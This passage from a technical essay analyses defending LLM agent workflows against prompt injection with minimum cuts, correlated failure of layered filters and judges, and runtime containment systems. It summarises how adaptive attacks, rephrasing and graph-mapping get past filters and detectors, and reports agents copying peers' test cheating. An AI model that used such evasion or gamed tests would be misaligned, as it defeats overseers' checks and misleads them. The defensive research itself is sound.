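If 0.05 is instead the chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success grows to 40% after ten tries and 99.4% after a hundred. Closing only the likely route therefore protects very well against an attacker who tries once, moderately against one who tries ten times, and hardly at all against one who tries a hundred times. If 0.05 is the chance that the route exists, because nobody is sure whether some old connection still works, more tries won't raise it.

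So premise (d) holds for some attackers and fails for others. Many criminals send the same email to thousands of companies and move on, and against them it makes sense to lower the expected loss as cheaply as possible. Someone who wants one particular company's records will keep trying, and only a complete cut stops them. In the two-route case, closing the 0.90 route is the right first purchase for either aim, but stopping there may be a mistake if the attacker is persistent, because the other route is still open.

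### Placing barriers that sometimes fail

In operations research, network interdiction is the problem of blocking an opponent's routes on a limited budget. Covering every route is enough when the barriers are perfect, but it can be the wrong use of that budget when they are unreliable.

Suppose the company in the two-route case can afford two filters, each of which stops 90% of attacks. With one filter on each route, attacks succeed with probabilities 0.09 and 0.005, for a total risk of 9.5%. With both on the likely route, the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.05, for a total risk of 5.9%, provided the two filters fail independently. Leaving one route unfiltered is better here, even against an attacker who always picks the route most likely to succeed. Malacaria and Zhang's formula favoured covering every route because an uncontrolled link in their graphs always let the attacker through.

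If the attacker sees the barriers before choosing a route, the defender tries to minimize the success probability of the best remaining route. In terms of lengths, each filter adds a fixed amount to its link, and the defender tries to make the shortest route as long as the budget allows. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a program can check every combination of controls for a workflow with a couple of dozen possible controls.

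Minimum cuts are useful again in a version of the problem where the defender can watch only one link at a time and the attacker doesn't know which. Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood analysed this version in 1995. In their solution, the defender gives each link a weight of 1 divided by the chance of catching an attack there, finds the minimum cut, and divides attention among its links in proportion to the links' weights.

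Suppose a reviewer at the office assistant's exits catches 80% of the bad messages they check on link 8 but only 40% of the bad web requests on link 9. The weights are 1.25 and 2.5, so the reviewer should choose at random which link to check, spending a third of the time on messages and two thirds on web requests. The reviewer then has a 27% chance of catching an attack through either exit. An even split would catch 40% of attacks through messages but only 20% through web requests, so the attacker would use web requests.

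### Two scoring schemes for agents

ATAG keeps only the highest score where routes meet, so the office assistant would score 0.15, about half the total risk of 0.304. The highest score is the right measure for an attacker who knows the best route and has one try. But it doesn't reflect the benefit of closing any other route. For example, closing link 9 lowers the total risk by a third but would leave the highest score at 0.15.

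The rates are a bigger problem, because they come largely from separate tests of different attacks on different models, not from successive steps of one attack. ATAG's scores for single agents aren't probabilities, since an agent with three interactions and a 64% success rate scores 1.92. Such scores can help rank agents, but they can't show whether a control is worth its price.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, published by Karim and colleagues in July 2026, calculates the risk of one path as

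risk = (F · Rᵢ · E · S · A) / K.

The numerator contains how often the threat occurs (F), how reachable the path is (Rᵢ), how easily an attacker can exploit it (E), how severe the outcome is (S), and how far the damage spreads (A). K measures the controls as the chance of catastrophe within a set time without them, divided by the chance with them.

Both chances come from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. The rate of each move depends only on the current state. Unlike a cut, the model includes the race between an attack and the people or software trying to contain it. For a bank's loan-processing agent, the paper gives a 22.3% chance of catastrophe with controls and K = 1.339, so the chance without them would be about 30%.

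The agent's final score is 966,412. Karim and colleagues state that their scores are comparative and not calibrated to money or physical loss, so the number is meaningful only when compared with another score from the same framework. Experts assigned the input values, and the formula treats the terms in its numerator as independent. When the team varied the inputs in 5,000 simulated runs, one in twenty produced a score above 2.3 million. The runs simulate the model rather than a bank's agent, so they show how uncertain the score is if the chosen input ranges are right.

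The 0.75-second window in both of the paper's examples is also odd for an agent. It suits the paper's warehouse robot, which has to stop before it hits something, but a note planted in the office assistant's memory can stay there for days.

K also has two limitations as a guide to choosing cuts. Because it is a ratio, halving a 90% chance of catastrophe and halving a 2% chance both give K = 2, so the other terms have to account for the difference. And if a control removes the path completely, the chance of catastrophe with controls is zero and the formula divides by zero. A defender can simply treat that risk as zero, but the division by zero means the framework is built for controls that weaken a link without removing it.

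The framework scores one path at a time, which is its biggest limitation for choosing a cut. Link 1 of the office assistant is valuable because four routes use it, which no single path's score can show. Karim and colleagues leave overlapping controls in systems with several agents to future work. The framework is better suited to comparing controls on a path that has to stay open. In the bank example, weakening detection raised the score much more than weakening the response or the recovery. That would be a reason to spend on detection first if the assigned values are roughly right.

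## Safeguards that fail together and attackers who adapt

In the two-route example, putting both filters on the likely route left less risk than putting one on each route, but only because the calculation assumed that the filters fail independently. If both filters always missed the same attacks, the second would add nothing, and the total risk would be 13.6% instead of 5.9%. The company would then do better with one filter on each route, which leaves at most 9.5%.

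Engineers call the practice of putting several safeguards in the way of one failure defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains its appeal by comparing a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with several that each fail 10% of the time. Two of the weaker techniques match the strong one, and each further technique divides the risk by ten, provided they all fail independently. The exact rule for two safeguards is

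P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

In an agent workflow, B is usually much more likely to fail when A has failed, so it is wrong to multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. The office assistant's three agents probably run on the same model, and the company has probably installed the same filter on several links. The same text also passes through all three agents, so an email that sounds like a routine request from an auditor can fool the Planner for the same reason that it fooled the Reader.

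### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A **common-cause failure** occurs when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several units to that root cause. If dirt blocks a pipe that serves two pressure sensors, the dirt is the root cause and the pipe is the coupling factor. If two agents that share a model follow the same injected instruction, the attacker's wording is the root cause and the model is the coupling factor.

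K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each unit's failures is common to all the units. If two filters each miss a share p of attacks, then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

For two filters that each miss 5% of attacks, this gives:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 30% | 1.6% |
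| 100% | 5% |

When β is 30%, almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Adding a third filter of the same kind would lower the risk only from 1.6% to 1.5%. Replacing one of the two filters with a less similar one, so that β fell to 10%, would more than halve the risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small common cause can dominate when the separate failure rates are low. With these filters, shared failures dominate once β passes about 5%.

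The model is crude because it assumes that a shared failure always defeats every unit. A fault tree can instead name the shared cause. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, do this for nuclear plants. If X is a weakness that both filters share, and a and b are their separate failures, then

```
filter A misses = a + X
filter B misses = b + X
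both miss       = a·b + X
```

Adding more filters with the same weakness doesn't help, because exploiting that weakness still defeats them all. Youngblood and colleagues describe much of the work in risk analysis as a search for such shared weaknesses.

### How often language models fail together

Under the safety standard IEC 61508, β for industrial hardware is usually between 0.5% and 10%. It seems to be much higher for language models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they happen, using 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

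| Safeguards | Missed separately | Missed together, if independent | Missed together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the judges' result corresponds to a β of about 46%. Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

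The two judges together provide 1.3 layers of protection, compared with 2.1 for the rules and one judge. Three of the four judges in the main test were Claude models, but a judge from a third company led to the same conclusion. Using judges from several vendors may therefore not help much.

A safeguard's score when tested alone was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. Yang couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from similar models and how much from actions that any judge would find hard. Knowing the cause matters for designing better judges, but the overlap weakens a pair of barriers either way.

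Programs written separately also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents and also found substantial shared failures.

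Models' errors on ordinary questions also suggest that safeguards can fail together, though this evidence is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. However, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same input, which is what a defender needs to know.

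*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

#### One text against several defences

Attacks can transfer from one model to another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues optimised strings of text against small open models and found that the strings also worked on some commercial models, with widely varying success. Gray Swan's fixed collection of injections succeeded against models from several companies, but the published rates don't show how often the same injection worked on two of the models.

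Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, come closer to testing a stack of defences. They put seven safeguards around a small, old open model and attacked each with prompts designed to get past it. When they gave all seven the same attack prompts, four let almost every prompt through. For two safeguards facing the same prompts,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

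where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two filters that each miss 5%, a correlation of 0.29 gives the same 1.6% as a β of 30%.

They also compared which kinds of harmful request an attacker could get past each safeguard. No two safeguards differed more clearly than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Some of the seven safeguards work in very different ways, so different designs do not guarantee different failures. The experiment used jailbreaks, where the user attacks the model, so the figures may not carry over to injection.

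#### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because one copies another. Reliability engineers treat this as a cascading failure, distinct from a common-cause failure, but it violates the assumption of independence just as badly.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In smaller teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

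This study examined cheating rather than hostile text injected by an outsider, and copying another agent's shortcut may be easier to trigger than leaking customer records. The effect also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and no agent in the networks cheated on the second problem.

When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. A filter that labels a hostile message but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore leave the link open, so the filter should remove the message.

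### Attackers who use the graph

Attackers can also map the graph of an agent workflow. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, built an attack that works out how a system's agents connect, picks a route from an exposed agent to one that can run commands, and tailors the hostile text to the agents along that route. The attacker can't see any internal messages, but sending the system ordinary requests and reading its final answers was enough to reconstruct the graph quite accurately, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Keeping the graph secret is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can query the system.

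They tested three agent frameworks, each with the agents connected in five ways and running on three models:

| Attacker's aim | Success using the graph | Success ignoring the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless diversion, such as inspecting an unrelated file | 42–78% | mostly 14–24% |
| Harmful action, such as deleting a file | 40–72% | 0–8% |

The attack that ignored the graph sent its text to every agent it could reach. It also lacked information about the agents' roles, so the graph-based attack's advantage reflects better wording as well as a better route. When the researchers kept the graph and took the shortest route, the success rate barely changed in layouts with only one good route but fell sharply in layouts with several. The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind today's, so the comparison between attacks is more informative than the success rates.

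The attack also succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios on two real applications, a research assistant and a trading system. In two of the three failures, the hostile text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again, which stopped the route as a cut would. In the third, the input was mostly market figures in a fixed format, which left little room for instructions. A company can create the same obstacle deliberately by restricting a link to numbers or choices from a fixed list.

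An outsider who emails the office assistant would find it harder to map, because only staff can give it tasks. But its replies may still reveal something about how its agents connect.

### Attacks tuned to a known defence

Liang and colleagues also built a defence, which blocked 94.8% of their attacks. They tested it against their existing attack, and such results often don't hold once an attacker studies the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Most of the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against one model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96% with a tuned attack.

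Their general method was to try an attack, see how the defence responded, revise the attack and repeat. They automated this process in several ways and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, one automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one contestant beat each scenario.

Injection detectors did no better than the other defences. Tuned attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, though they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their main experiments tested each defence separately, which supports this conclusion less directly than attacking a whole stack would.

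Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a whole stack of safeguards. Estimates that combined the safeguards' separate results overstated the stack's protection in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless prompts, predicting 60% when the actual rate was 83%. One safeguard, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attack had shifted the detector's readings into the harmless range.

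The best of the seven, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, let through 3% of attacks at first. It let through 19% when the researchers switched to another kind of attack, even though that attack had a thirtieth of the search budget.

An attacker who can rehearse also benefits more from any overlap in what the filters miss. Two independent filters that each miss 5% let one email in 400 past both. An attacker with copies of both filters can test drafts until one passes, then send only that one. A low joint miss rate therefore lengthens the attacker's preparation but doesn't necessarily make the final attempt less likely to work.

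All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues beat depended on how a model responds to text, so these results don't apply to enforced controls. Yang's rules are an intermediate case because ordinary software applies them, but they work by matching suspicious patterns, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set they weren't designed for. An allow-list is more robust because it specifies what may pass, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an action that isn't on the list.

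### Cuts with more than one barrier on every route

A minimal cut has no protection against such failures because, by definition, each of its links is the only barrier on at least one route. In {8, 9}, link 8 is the only barrier on route 1-3-8, and link 9 is the only one on route 2-9. Choosing the cheapest cut removes every spare barrier.

A **k-fold cut** places at least k barriers on every route, chosen so that no single weakness defeats two barriers on the same route. An attacker who exploits any k − 1 weaknesses still meets a working barrier on every route. An ordinary cut is the case k = 1. With one barrier per link, k can't be larger than the number of links on the shortest route, so the office assistant can have at most a two-fold cut.

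If no barriers share a weakness, a k-fold cut always contains k ordinary cuts with no link in common, and linear programming finds the cheapest one quickly. Shared weaknesses make the search harder, much as shared credentials did for ordinary cuts. Checking a proposed two-fold cut is still easy. For each weakness, the defender removes every barrier that has it and looks for an open route. If there is one, the proposed cut fails.

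Suppose the company has filters on links 1 and 2, an AI reviewer on link 8 and a network allow-list on link 9. The reviewer runs on the same model as the filters. Route 1-3-8 has two barriers, but an attack that fools the model gets past both. If ordinary software checks the recipients on link 8 instead, the same attack still has to get past that check.

#### Top event prevention

Nuclear engineers have a similar method called top event prevention. It starts from the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which in a security problem are the minimal attack sets. The analyst chooses a smallest collection of events to prevent that includes at least a required number of events from every set. If that number is one, the result is a defensive cut set. Richard Worrell, who wrote the fault-tree program SETS, and Robert Youngblood developed the idea in the 1990s. In *Multiattribute Top Event Prevention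 Analysis*, Youngblood (2024) credits David Blanchard with rescuing the method from obscurity and applying it for many clients.

Nuclear plants also show why the barriers need to differ from one another. Early American rules required a plant to survive the failure of any single component, and many designers complied by installing identical sets of equipment. Youngblood and colleagues point out that a plant that met the rule could still lose every set to one common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protective systems differ in what they measure, the technology they use and where they get their power.

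Youngblood and colleagues have been adapting the method to cyberattacks. They argue that a plant can't use a low estimated probability of attack to justify leaving a scenario uncovered, because nobody has a credible basis for the estimate. They would prefer to measure how difficult each attack is, but don't yet have a working measure. Counting barriers of different kinds is a rough substitute that requires no probabilities.

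#### When the office assistant needs a second pair

Adding {1, 2} to {8, 9} gives every route in the office assistant two barriers. Closing all four links would cost 21 instead of 5 and would cut the assistant off from the outside world. No two-fold cut has a lower cost, since route 2-9 has only two links and both need a barrier. A real company would let most traffic through, using filters on the entrances and allow-lists on the exits, so the relevant cost is running the filters and losing the legitimate mail they block.

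Suppose the company expects one serious attack a year, a successful attack would cost it $1 million, and each pair of controls fails against 5% of attacks. These figures are also invented.

| Controls | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| {8, 9} alone | 5% | $50,000 |
| {1, 2} and {8, 9}, all failures shared | 5% | $50,000 |
| {1, 2} and {8, 9}, 30% of failures shared | 1.6% | about $16,000 |
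| {1, 2} and {8, 9}, no failures shared | 0.25% | $2,500 |

The filters on {1, 2} are therefore worth up to $47,500 a year if they share no weakness with the exit controls, about $34,000 if 30% of failures are shared, and nothing if all failures are shared. They are worth only about $5,000 against an attacker who has practiced until 90% of attempts get through. They make the most sense for a company whose exit controls could plausibly fail, as Copilot's did, and that mainly faces mass mailings from people who haven't studied its filters.

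For the customer records, {5, 6} is a better second pair. Closing {5, 6} and {8, 9} costs 8, and every minimal attack set then includes at least two closed links. Database permissions can enforce one pair and network rules the other, but an attacker could reopen both pairs if one administrator account controlled them, so the company should use separate accounts. Closing {5, 6} does not stop fraudulent messages that need no records, and the filters on {1, 2} may be the only affordable second barrier against those.

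## Cuts tested on running agents

The office assistant's cuts have not yet been tested on a running agent. Several systems from 2026 do close links while agents run, and their tests provide evidence on premise (b), that a control closes its link, and premise (c), that the defender knows the costs well enough. *PACE*, from October, computes a minimum cut just before each tool call, and *Airlock*, from November, computes one after an alert. The others use fixed rules or filters, which helps show whether computing the minimum is worth the extra effort.

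### Cutting one tool call at a time

PACE is a software layer between an agent and its tools. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, PACE freezes the call and adds it to a graph of what the agent has done so far in the task. The nodes are pieces of data, tool calls and resources such as files, and the arrows show how data moved between them. The sources are anything that came from outside the user's request (web pages, tool results, stored memories, tool descriptions) and protected values such as passwords and personal data. The sink is the effect of the pending call, if the rules class that effect as unsafe.

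*PACE* can cut only the pending call's links. It gives every past link an infinite weight because software can't undo what has already happened, such as the agent reading a hostile email two steps ago.

This makes the minimum cut simple to find. Every route to the sink enters the pending call through one of its arguments and leaves through the single link from the call to its effect. PACE can cut that last link, which blocks the call, or cut every argument that a source can reach. Cutting only some of those arguments leaves a route open, and cutting anything more is unnecessary. PACE therefore compares only these two cuts, which takes one search through the graph.

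If the office assistant's Planner is about to email a colleague and only the attachment came from a hostile message, removing the attachment might be less disruptive than blocking the email. PACE allows this only if the organisation has declared that whatever replaces the attachment reveals nothing about the original, including its length, and that the agent would have sent the email whatever the attachment was. The second condition is hard to promise because the attachment may be why the model chose to send the email, so PACE usually blocks it.

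A separate check compares the call's effect with what the user authorised, regardless of route. Ordinary software turns the user's request into limits on things such as operations, recipients and budgets, and nothing the model writes can widen them. A call has to meet nine such conditions.

### Why reviewing a tool in advance may not be enough

*PACE* argues against skipping these checks for tools a company has already reviewed. Its example is an add-on that emails whatever text the model supplies, with a written description that tells the model how to compose that text. The harmless and malicious versions have identical code. The harmless description prescribes a fixed template, while the malicious one tells the model to copy a password into the message.

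A reviewer who looks only at the code must reach the same verdict on both versions. Approving both would let the malicious one leak, so to prevent leaks the reviewer has to keep the runtime check for both, even though one is harmless.

The proof depends on the review being unable to tell the versions apart. A reviewer who reads the description might notice the request for a password, although an attacker can try to disguise it. The proof also doesn't apply to a tool whose code determines everything it sends, or to one that the company accepts because it trusts the publisher. But for add-ons that consist largely of instructions to a model, it is a good reason not to delete a link from the graph just because somebody approved the tool.

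### Choosing a cut after an alert

Airlock starts later, after one agent has produced something wrong and others may have used it. It keeps a provenance graph of what each agent read and when. After an alert, it traces forward from the faulty output and marks everything that used it, directly or through other agents. It does not mark an agent that read a file before the file became faulty.

The history can't be cut here either, so *Airlock* builds a second graph that contains the work still in progress, the actions it could lead to, and the switches that could stop those actions. A switch might pause an agent, hold back a message or withdraw a permission. The minimum cut is the lowest-weight set of switches that separates the marked work from every protected action.

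Some switches act too late to help. Airlock counts a switch as closing a link only if

now + planning allowance + delay in reaching the switch < earliest time the link can act.

By default, the allowance is 50 milliseconds and the delay is 400 milliseconds. A switch could stop a payment due in two seconds but not one due in a third of a second, so Airlock has to look elsewhere for a cut that stops the faster payment.

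Finding the minimum-weight set of switches is NP-hard in general, as it is for any cut where one control closes several links. But a single max-flow calculation is enough if each switch acts at one point in the graph and any two switches at the same point close sets of links that are either disjoint or nested. Two of the office assistant's switches meet this condition because pausing the Researcher closes links 7 and 9, while blocking only its outside requests closes link 9. A credential shared by the Planner and the Researcher breaks the condition because revoking it closes links 8 and 9, which start at different agents. Airlock handles one such exception by solving the problem twice, once with the credential revoked and once without. Each further exception doubles the number of calculations, so Airlock switches to a slower exact method when there are more than twelve.

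Because agents keep working while this happens, Airlock first places its holds and waits for every site to confirm them and send its records up to that point. It then recomputes the cut and releases the holds it no longer needs. In the main tests, the median wait was 0.18 seconds.

### Did closing the routes stop the attacks?

PACE tested its parts by switching them on and off separately on 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, using the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. Path cutting alone lowered attack success from 37.4% to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 25.0% to zero on AgentDyn, which covers shopping, coding and everyday errands. On PASB, which attacks a personal assistant partly through its memory, the rate fell only from 41.4% to 31.0%. The remaining attacks presumably used flows that the graph didn't record or effects that the rules didn't class as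 unsafe.

Checking authority alone reduced the attack success rate to zero on AgentDojo and PASB and to 1.7% on AgentDyn. Each combination ran only once, and *PACE* doesn't claim that the differences are statistically significant, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance.

The complete system let some attacks through when its developers ran the full benchmarks on three models. On AgentDojo, it lowered the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 48% to zero on Qwen, from nearly 100% to 5.1% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 100% to 8.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna. On another benchmark, ASB, up to 10.5% of attacks of one type still succeeded. On InjecAgent, the second stage of a data theft had a 30.8% success rate with Luna, but the whole theft succeeded in only 0.7% of cases.

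An authority check can't stop an attacker who wants something the user has allowed. AgentDojo pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals, and in 375 of its 629 pairings the goal is outside the user's authority. In the other 254, the authorisation condition alone doesn't rule out the attack, though one of the other eight conditions might. The share of these pairings is highest for tasks in the messaging app Slack (66 of 105), followed by banking (84 of 144). If an employee tells the office assistant to "deal with today's email", the fake auditor's request could easily be within that authority too.

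This matters for PACE's test against an adaptive attacker. The researchers picked 30 pairings in which the goal was outside the user's authority and left out banking. A program had up to 50 tries at each pairing, revising its attack based on how the agent and the defence responded. It succeeded in 21 of the 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%, and attackers in practice would also try goals inside the user's authority.

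In this test, the agent was fooled 157 times into attempting exactly the call the attacker wanted, and PACE blocked every one. This may be the test's most useful result because it is direct evidence for premise (b) when the control is enforced. The control held even though the model failed repeatedly.

#### The certified version and the tested version

*PACE* proves that no recorded route stays open under its certified design, provided the graph, the labels and the controls are correct. All of its experiments used a different configuration, in which the authority check can restore a call that path cutting had blocked. This reopens the route, so the proof doesn't cover the tested configuration. That configuration has the weaker guarantee that an unauthorised action that can't be undone or that reaches the outside can run only if someone has declared a repair for that kind of call, again assuming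 correct labels.

The gap exists because the certified version never restores a blocked call, so it would probably complete no more tasks than path cutting alone, which completed very few.

### Containing a fault that has already spread

*Airlock* compared ten ways of responding to a fault in 54 runs each. A run counted as clean if no action based on the faulty output reached a protected target after the alert. "Work kept" is the median share of the threatened but healthy work that finished without being redone.

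| Response to the alert | Clean runs | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 | 100% |
| Close the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop all tasks downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block every protected action | 54 | 65% |
| Quarantine everything the fault reached | 54 | 83% |
| Hold the affected outputs and actions without pausing any agent | 54 | 94% |
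| Greedy cut | 54 | 100% |
| Minimum cut that ignores deadlines | 54 | 100% |
| Minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

The first three act at or near the source, and they failed because other agents had already read the faulty output. A cut at the source may come too late if it is made only after an alert.

These runs used simple programs with fixed plans in place of language models. A separate experiment used real models to prepare meeting rooms, switch lamps and post announcements from a shared calendar. It comprised 161 runs with six combinations of models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. In most runs the researchers corrupted a calendar booking, and the model that read it always treated it as correct. Without containment, wrong lamp commands and announcements followed. With either the quarantine or the minimum cut, none took effect after the alert. Airlock held back 704 lamp commands, and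 the lamps' own records show that none got through. As with PACE, the enforced controls worked even though the models were misled.

Both experiments make the generous assumption that the alert arrives on schedule and correctly names the origin of the fault. When an alert named only a later symptom, each of the three methods tested was clean in only 9 of 12 runs, because containing the symptom missed other branches that the original fault had reached. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limits, but Airlock relies on other tools to detect wrong output.

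It also assumes that faults aren't designed to evade it. That assumption fits a corrupted calendar better than an attacker, who could arrange for the harmful action to happen before anyone raises an alert. It can't affect actions that have already happened. In one test, seven wrong lamp commands had gone out by the time of the alert, and thirteen could still be prevented.

Airlock stopped working well when the workflow grew to 63 agents. Records reached the central coordinator 30 to 90 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Airlock detected that it couldn't confirm containment and kept its holds in place, but by then many of the actions had happened. Even if the cut is correct and the control works as designed, premise (b) fails when the order to close the link comes too late.

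### Controls that depend on recognising an attack

SafeFlow (July 2026) uses a language model to label parts of the workflow, for example as reading credentials or sending data outside. Ordinary software with fixed rules passes the labels along as agents hand work to each other. It delays any irreversible action until it can examine the whole workflow, then blocks the action if a forbidden source connects to it.

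Across four benchmarks, this lowered average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. Many of the attacks were harmful requests from the user, so the figures aren't directly comparable with PACE's. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels travel between agents, attack success rose to 22.8%, because losing track of where something came from reopened routes that the rules would have closed.

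The rules apply reliably once the labels exist, but they depend on the labels being correct, and an attacker can try to cause wrong ones. *SafeFlow* reports that attack success rose to between 20.9% and 24.5% when attackers hid the sensitive parts, split them among agents or disguised the tools involved, and to 32.3% with one standard jailbreaking method. SafeFlow still did much better than no defence in each of these tests.

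*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, July 2026) tested filters at six points where text passes between users, tools, memory and agents. Each filter compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that is too similar in meaning. The filters run outside the agents' models and always treat the same text the same way. An attack counted as successful if the system's final answer contained a marker word.

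On two small open models, the filters lowered the success of attacks in the user's message from 80% to 3% and from 77% to 10%. When the attacker reworded the instructions to avoid the listed phrases, the filters lowered success only from 63% to 60% on one model and left it at 57% on the other. Like the pattern-matching rules that Yang tested, these filters run in ordinary software but check wording, so an attacker can still evade them by rephrasing, whereas PACE and Airlock act on the action itself.

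The experiment also shows that repeating a filter can add little protection. When the researchers removed the filter on the user's message, the five remaining filters further along the route blocked only 3 of 30 attacks on one model and 2 of 30 on the other, and attack success returned to 73% and 77%. The route would still appear to have several barriers on an attack graph.

Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack, which few such studies do. They ran 90 attacks through tools and memory against Llama 3.1, a small open model. The model ignored all 90 when there were no filters, and the filters blocked all 90 when they were added. Attack success was zero both times, so in that test the filters stopped no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. They might still be worth having in case the next model is easier to fool, but a company can't tell what a cut contributes by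 measuring attack success only with the cut in place.

### Did it matter that the cut was minimal?

On AgentDyn, PACE examined 6,647 calls and found a cut to make in 5,842 of them, but it never ran a call with only the offending arguments removed. The optimisation therefore used only one of its two options in practice. *PACE* acknowledges that cutting arguments is rarely possible for calls that a model chose.

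Airlock's cuts can differ more because they can choose among many switches. Even so, the greedy cut did about as well as the exact cut in the main tests. The runs covered 16 combinations of workload and alert time. On average, the exact cut kept at least five points more work than the greedy cut in two combinations, at least five points less in three, and about the same amount in eleven. *Airlock* attributes the similar results to the small workflows, in which a contaminated branch typically had only one or two places to cut.

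The minimum cut also had a small advantage over quarantine in these tests. It kept 4.3 percentage points more work on average, a difference within the margin of error.

The difference was larger when faulty agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In ten runs at the highest rate of spread, the minimum cut kept all of the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%. The researchers didn't run the greedy cut there, so the gain may come from having narrower switches than quarantine, and a greedy choice of the same switches might have done just as well. The gain didn't appear in their simulations, which covered 1,860 pairs of runs with milder and heavier spread. There the minimum cut kept 0.8 points less work than quarantine, but its share of clean runs was 0.9 points higher.

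In simulations without active spread, blocking only at the exits, by holding back the protected actions of contaminated agents, matched the minimum cut's safety in 839 of 840 runs. With active spread, contaminated agents went on contaminating others, so the share of clean runs was 5.3 points lower than with the minimum cut and the share of work kept was 6.2 points lower. For a workflow like the office assistant, with two exits and a fixed set of agents, I expect a simple rule at the exits to achieve most of what an optimiser can.

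When the researchers delayed control messages by four seconds, a minimum cut that ignored deadlines let one harmful action through in twelve runs, while the cut that accounted for them let none through. This is weak evidence that accounting for deadlines helps, as expected.

These results give no reason to prefer a greedy method where an exact one is available. Airlock's exact max-flow calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds, far less than sending a message to a switch. The tests suggest that a defender gains more from knowing which work is contaminated, and from having narrow switches to stop it, than from choosing the best set of switches.

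### What the cuts cost in useful work

PACE's component test shows how much a cut can reduce the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by that share.

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | PASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% / 76.8% | 25.0% / 66.7% | 41.4% / 100% |
| Path cutting | 0% / 13.6% | 0% / 0% | 31.0% / 0% |
| Authority check | 0% / 64.6% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 100% |
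| Both | 0% / 65.2% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 100% |
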